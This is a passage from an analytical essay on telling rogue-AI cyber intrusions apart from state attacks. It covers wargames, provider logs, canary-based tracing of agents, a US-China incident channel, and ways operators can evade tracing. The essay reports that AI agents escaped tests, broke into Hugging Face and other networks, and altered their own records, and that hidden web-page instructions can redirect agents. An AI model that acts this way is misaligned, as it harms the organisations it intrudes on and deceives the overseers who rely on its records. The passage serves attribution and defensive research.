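In the game about Russia, a cyberattack had cut power to several American cities in winter, just as Russia was about to renew its war in Ukraine. One private security firm blamed the Russian government with high confidence, while another thought an activist group was responsible, possibly one in Romania. The intelligence agencies had not reached a judgement. When the organisers asked at the end whether the United States was at war, six of the ten players said yes. According to Harding and colleagues, these six seemed willing to accept a low-confidence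 assessment, particularly because of Russia's hostility towards Ukraine. The other four still questioned who had carried out the attack and why.

Players went further in the game about China. In its scenario, someone had poisoned Chicago's drinking water by interfering with a treatment plant while China was blockading Taiwan. The methods looked like those of a Chinese military unit, but there was no hard evidence, and the agencies had low confidence that the attackers were based in China. Nine of the 11 players said that the United States was at war. They were judging the blockade and the disruption of American military communications as well as the poisoning, and probably wouldn't have said so about the poisoning alone. Harding and colleagues observed that the Taiwan crisis seemed to "tamp down questions over who was responsible", though one player argued that the attack might not be Chinese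 and that it was too early to respond.

These results fit the invented example reasonably well, since players in both games based their suspicions in large part on a confrontation elsewhere, where they would normally rely on evidence about the intruder. But the results are weak evidence. CSIS ran each game once, with about ten players. The published Russian scenario states that Russian military intelligence set off the malware, and it isn't clear whether the players saw that sentence. In all three games the culprit was a state and no rogue AI was involved, so the players who suspected Russia or China were right, and the games can't show how often such players would wrongly blame a state.

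Doubt also slowed the players down. In the Russian game, some wanted to name Russia at once, while others said they could do little without a firmer attribution and worried about persuading allies. Some wanted to be able to back down if the attacker turned out to be a criminal group. Even if an anomaly doesn't convince officials that the rival is innocent, it may make them hesitate, which gives investigators more time.

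The players' indifference to intent is less reassuring. Harding and colleagues had expected them to ask what the attacker meant to do, but they didn't, and when the organisers raised the question, most said it didn't matter. That is understandable if thousands of people are dead and everyone agrees that a state is responsible. But asking what an attacker wanted is one of the more natural ways to discover that no government was behind the attack, and officials who don't ask may never learn that the intruder was looking for language exams.

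Some proposals would make officials even less likely to ask. In *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, her testimony to a congressional subcommittee in January 2026, Harding recommended that the United States announce that it will assume any cyberattack on critical infrastructure has a destructive intent and respond accordingly. She wants to deter states such as China and Iran, and still distinguishes their attacks from crime. The rule could well discourage a government that is considering sabotage, but it would not discourage an AI that had escaped from a test and broken into a water company. American officials would then start by assuming that somebody had meant to destroy something.

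## What evidence could show that no state was behind an intrusion?

Suppose the adviser who suspects a rogue AI persuades the minister to wait a few days before accusing the neighbour. The adviser already has good evidence that an AI did the work, and now has to show that nobody told it to break in. This is harder than proving that the neighbour gave an order, which only requires finding one, because she has to know every instruction the agent received and be confident that none is missing.

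She would probably do better to look for a full explanation of how the agent got into the ministry without being ordered to. The Hugging Face case is convincing mainly because investigators could follow the agents' reasoning from their test task to the datasets they opened. That account leaves nothing for a government order to explain.

### What the agent was told

The best place to find such an explanation is provider logs, an AI developer's or cloud company's records of what its models and customers did. When a model runs on a company's servers, the agent's software has to send the task and whatever the agent has just read to those servers. If the company keeps these requests and the model's replies, its logs should contain the agent's instructions, the commands it chose and often some written reasoning. In the ministry case, the logs might show that someone had asked for a survey of language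 teaching and that the agent had then decided to look for old exams on government servers.

However, the instructions in a log may be a cover story, like the one GTG-1002's operators gave Claude. An innocent task is better evidence if it makes sense for the customer, for example if the account belongs to a language-course publisher that has used the agent for months.

The log may also be genuine but incomplete. The provider sees only what passes between the agent and the model, so it can't see what the operator said to colleagues or did on other computers. Someone might also have redirected the publisher's agent into the ministry by hiding an instruction in a web page the agent was likely to read. The publisher would then be innocent, but the neighbour might still be responsible. Investigators therefore need to check what the agent read as well as what its owner told it.

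An agent's written reasoning can reveal a motive the victim would never guess. But OpenAI's agents altered some of their own records, so investigators should check the reasoning against logs the agent couldn't change, such as the ministry's.

### Tracing an agent to an account

Investigators first have to find the right log among all the sessions that AI companies were running at the time. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. The victim can see what the agent does but not whose account it uses, while the provider can see the account but not what the agent does to other people's computers. To link the agent's actions to an account, investigators put a canary, a distinctive piece of content, where the agent will read it.

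Suppose the ministry's intruder keeps returning to the exam folder. Technicians add a file with an invented reference code in its name and record when the agent lists the folder. The police, or another body the AI companies have agreed to deal with, send the companies the code and ask them to search their logs for a few minutes around that time. The agent can't read the name without sending it to the model, so the code should turn up in one account's records. The company that holds the account can then suspend it, or identify its owner to investigators through a legal process. It doesn't have to show them anyone else's conversations.

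The ministry may not need to plant anything. Chocron and colleagues note that any passage the agent has read can be used if it is long enough and unique within the period searched. A sentence from an old exam could identify the account after the intruder had left, if the ministry knew when the agent read it and the AI company still had its logs. If the intruder had read only the border files, the ministry would have to send the company, which might be foreign, a secret sentence.

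An operator who expects such a search can have software reword everything before the model sees it, which destroys an exact code. To counter this, the researchers designed semantic canaries, which are combinations of ordinary properties such as a page's purpose, layout and style. Investigators secretly choose a few properties from a list of about 30 and work them into the content. The provider then looks for sessions that contain most of them. The operator doesn't know which properties the investigators chose and must change many to be safe, which can damage information the agent needs.

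The researchers tested the idea on simulated chats, web pages and an AI agent that attempted 15 purpose-built hacking exercises. When nobody tried to evade the search, they recovered every exact code they had planted in the chats and the hacking exercises. The table gives the results for semantic canaries with five chosen properties. In the third column, the operator rewords everything. In the fourth, the operator also knows the full list of properties and rewrites any it finds.

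| Setting | Found with no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions or pages wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Chats | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting nearly defeated the method in the chats, which are so short that each property has few places to appear. But it hampered the hacking agent, whose success rate fell from 39% to 17% in separate runs with six chosen properties.

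The last column is the most worrying for the ministry. A provider that had 10,000 sessions running at the time and wrongly matched 3.6% of them would list about 360 unrelated sessions alongside the one responsible. Chocron and colleagues intend the list only as a starting point for human review, and a second canary on another night should shorten it. The error rate at a real company could also be quite different, since the figure for hacking comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, all on the same 15 exercises. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find.

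Exact codes have hardly any of these problems and should work well if the account's owner has nothing to hide, so the method is more promising for tracing an accident than for catching a careful spy. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a search limited to customers' accounts might have missed them.

The method doesn't cover models that operators run on their own computers, and it assumes that the provider answers honestly. An intelligence service could avoid it by running its own copy of an open-weight model or using a domestic company that takes its orders. So if several foreign AI companies search properly and find nothing, the ministry learns little about whether the neighbour was responsible.

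### Traffic records and spies

Network traffic can help investigators work out which company to ask. If the ministry's technicians get access to the rented server the intruder worked from, they may find that it contacted an AI provider just before each command. Encryption would hide the contents, but the address and times would be useful. If the server contacted no provider, the model may have been running on that server or on another machine behind it.

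Traffic records might also show someone connecting to steer the agent, though a lack of such connections wouldn't rule out an operator like the one in Zhuhai.

Spies can sometimes find out more directly whether a state ordered an intrusion. They might overhear the rival state's hackers asking each other whose operation it was, which would be good evidence that those hackers weren't responsible. More often they would hear nothing, and the value of that as evidence depends on how much of the hackers' communication they normally intercept.

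Suppose the neighbour is initially ten times as likely as a rogue AI to be responsible. If the minister's spies had a 30% chance of detecting a real order for the intrusion, finding none lowers the odds to seven to one. If they had a 90% chance, the odds become even. Few intelligence services can see that much of a rival's secret work, and those that think they can may be overconfident.

### Who has the records

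A developer's admission could give the adviser the agent's identity, its instructions and an explanation. The location of the records largely determines whether she hears the admission and whether the minister believes it.

| Who has the records | Could the ministry learn the truth? | Would it have reason to believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer in its own country that notices | Yes, probably within days | Yes; its courts and police can demand the records |
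| A developer in its own country that doesn't notice | Probably, if someone asks for the right search while the logs exist | Yes, once the developer finds the session; an earlier denial is worth little |
| A developer in the neighbour's country | Only if the developer or its government cooperates | Not much, unless outsiders can inspect the records |
| Nobody but the operator, because the agent runs on an open-weight model that no provider sees | Perhaps never | Only if investigators find the computer it ran on, with a fairly complete record |

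OpenAI was in the first two situations at different times in July. A developer that hasn't noticed its involvement may sincerely deny it, but is much less likely to answer wrongly if the ministry asks it to search for a particular sentence at a particular time.

Many governments have no major domestic AI developer, so they would often depend on an ally's developer for evidence. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia and the United States are allies, so Australian officials had little reason to suspect American spying. If the same agent had got into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to rely on an American company's account, probably backed by Washington.

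A developer in the neighbour's country might have a complete and truthful record showing a badly designed test and an agent that went looking for language exams. The ministry couldn't compel the company to hand over the record. If the company volunteered it, the minister would wonder whether the neighbour's government had helped to write it. This is the most likely way for a rogue AI to cause a lasting false accusation, because the minister suspects the people who have the proof.

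If the agent runs on an open-weight model, investigators may have no company to ask. They may still recover the agent's instructions and notes if they find the computer it ran on. But an agent that moves between hijacked computers could have left its original instructions on a machine that someone has since wiped. Failing to find an order in its later notes would then prove very little. However, many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, whose logs Chocron and colleagues' method could search.

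### When a state says its AI acted alone

A state caught spying could also blame a rogue AI. Until recently this would have sounded absurd, but the state can now point to Hugging Face as a precedent. It could even write false instructions for a security test in advance, much as the Cairn attackers did for their models, and produce them if anyone noticed the intrusion.

Other governments couldn't dismiss every claim that an intrusion was an accident, because some may be true. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that states will inevitably develop fully autonomous hacking agents, and that people have paid too little attention to the risk of losing control of them. If that is right, a government will eventually have to explain a real accident to a sceptical victim.

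A neighbouring government's claim that it wasn't behind an intrusion into a ministry is most credible if it comes before anyone has accused that government. Telling the ministry about an intrusion it hasn't noticed would mean giving up access that a spy would want to keep, though the government might do so if it knew the ministry was about to find the intruder anyway. Once the ministry has found the intruder, the government gives up almost nothing by making the claim.

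The neighbour could add details that only someone with the agent's records would know, such as which exams it opened and in what order. The minister could check these against her own logs, and a match would be good evidence that the agent came from the neighbour's laboratory. But a neighbour that had sent the agent deliberately would have the same details, so she would still need to know why the agent had left the laboratory.

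Records that the neighbour couldn't have rewritten afterwards would be more useful. For example, a laboratory could send an outside body a hash of its logs every day. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The outside body would learn nothing about the contents, but could later confirm that the logs were the originals. A determined government could still run some agents off the record or log a false task from the start, but it would have to prepare the deception before it knew that it needed one.

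Inspectors could look for gaps in those records, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI. An intelligence service would be very reluctant to let them in, because its logs would reveal its methods and other targets, so a refusal is only moderate evidence of guilt. The two governments might accept inspectors from a third country, who could read the logs and report only what instructions the agent was given.

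The agent's other victims may be better evidence, since the minister wouldn't have to rely on the neighbour's records. An accident would be much more plausible if the agent had also broken into the neighbour's own tax office that week, and the tax office had complained before the ministry did. OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's network as well as Hugging Face's. A spy could stage something similar, but would have to damage their own government's systems to create the alibi.

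A plain denial is harder to check than a confession. A government would deny the intrusion whether or not it was guilty, so a denial hardly changes the likelihood that it was responsible. A company in the neighbour's country could support the denial by searching its logs for the ministry's sentence and reporting no match. The ministry could check a reported match by asking for the session and comparing it with its own logs, but a report of no match gives it nothing to compare.

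The ministry could partly test the company's search by secretly opening an account, sending the model another unusual sentence, and then asking the company to look for both sentences. If the company failed to find the second, its search would have been careless or dishonest. If it found only the second, it might still be hiding the session that contained the first. The test would therefore be better at catching a company that hadn't searched properly than one that was lying.

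### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The ministry and the neighbour have no agreed way to exchange this sort of evidence. The United States and China have at least decided to create one. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's nearly identical confirmation. The two governments also agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits.

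The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed the idea a few days earlier as a way to report AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). In November he said the talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The White House announcement gave no starting date. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

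There was little visible progress over the next two months. In early October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described a notification system as a future U.S. proposal. Bessent discussed the channel again on 10 November but didn't say whether it was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. It is unclear whether either government has used the channel, and they might well keep any use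 secret.

Its usefulness for attribution depends on which incidents it covers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. That would cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face if it crossed the border. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. That narrower rule wouldn't cover an AI agent that quietly broke into a foreign ministry, although officials could easily mistake it for a spy.

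Triolo said that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to tell it about serious incidents. Otherwise, if the company responsible hadn't noticed the intrusion or hadn't told anyone, an American official could wrongly assure Beijing that no American AI was involved.

Even a quick message from the other government would only be a claim. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". The channel could help most by carrying information the other side can check. One government could send a sentence and a time for the other's AI companies to search for. It could also warn that an agent had escaped, and describe what it was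 doing, before the victim noticed the intrusion. The players in RAND's exercise wanted faster attribution, and either message could save days.

Both governments would have reasons to withhold information. Sharing the sentence might reveal what the intruder had read, and replying might reveal an unreleased model or a secret test. Triolo expected the channel's durability to depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

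The two governments could start by reporting small accidents, which are less embarrassing to admit. If Beijing had reported several minor escapes that American victims later confirmed, Washington would have more reason to believe its report of a serious one. A government might also build up that record so that it could later pass off its own intrusion as an escape. But it could probably do this only once, because a rival that discovered the lie would be unlikely to believe its next warning, even if it was true.
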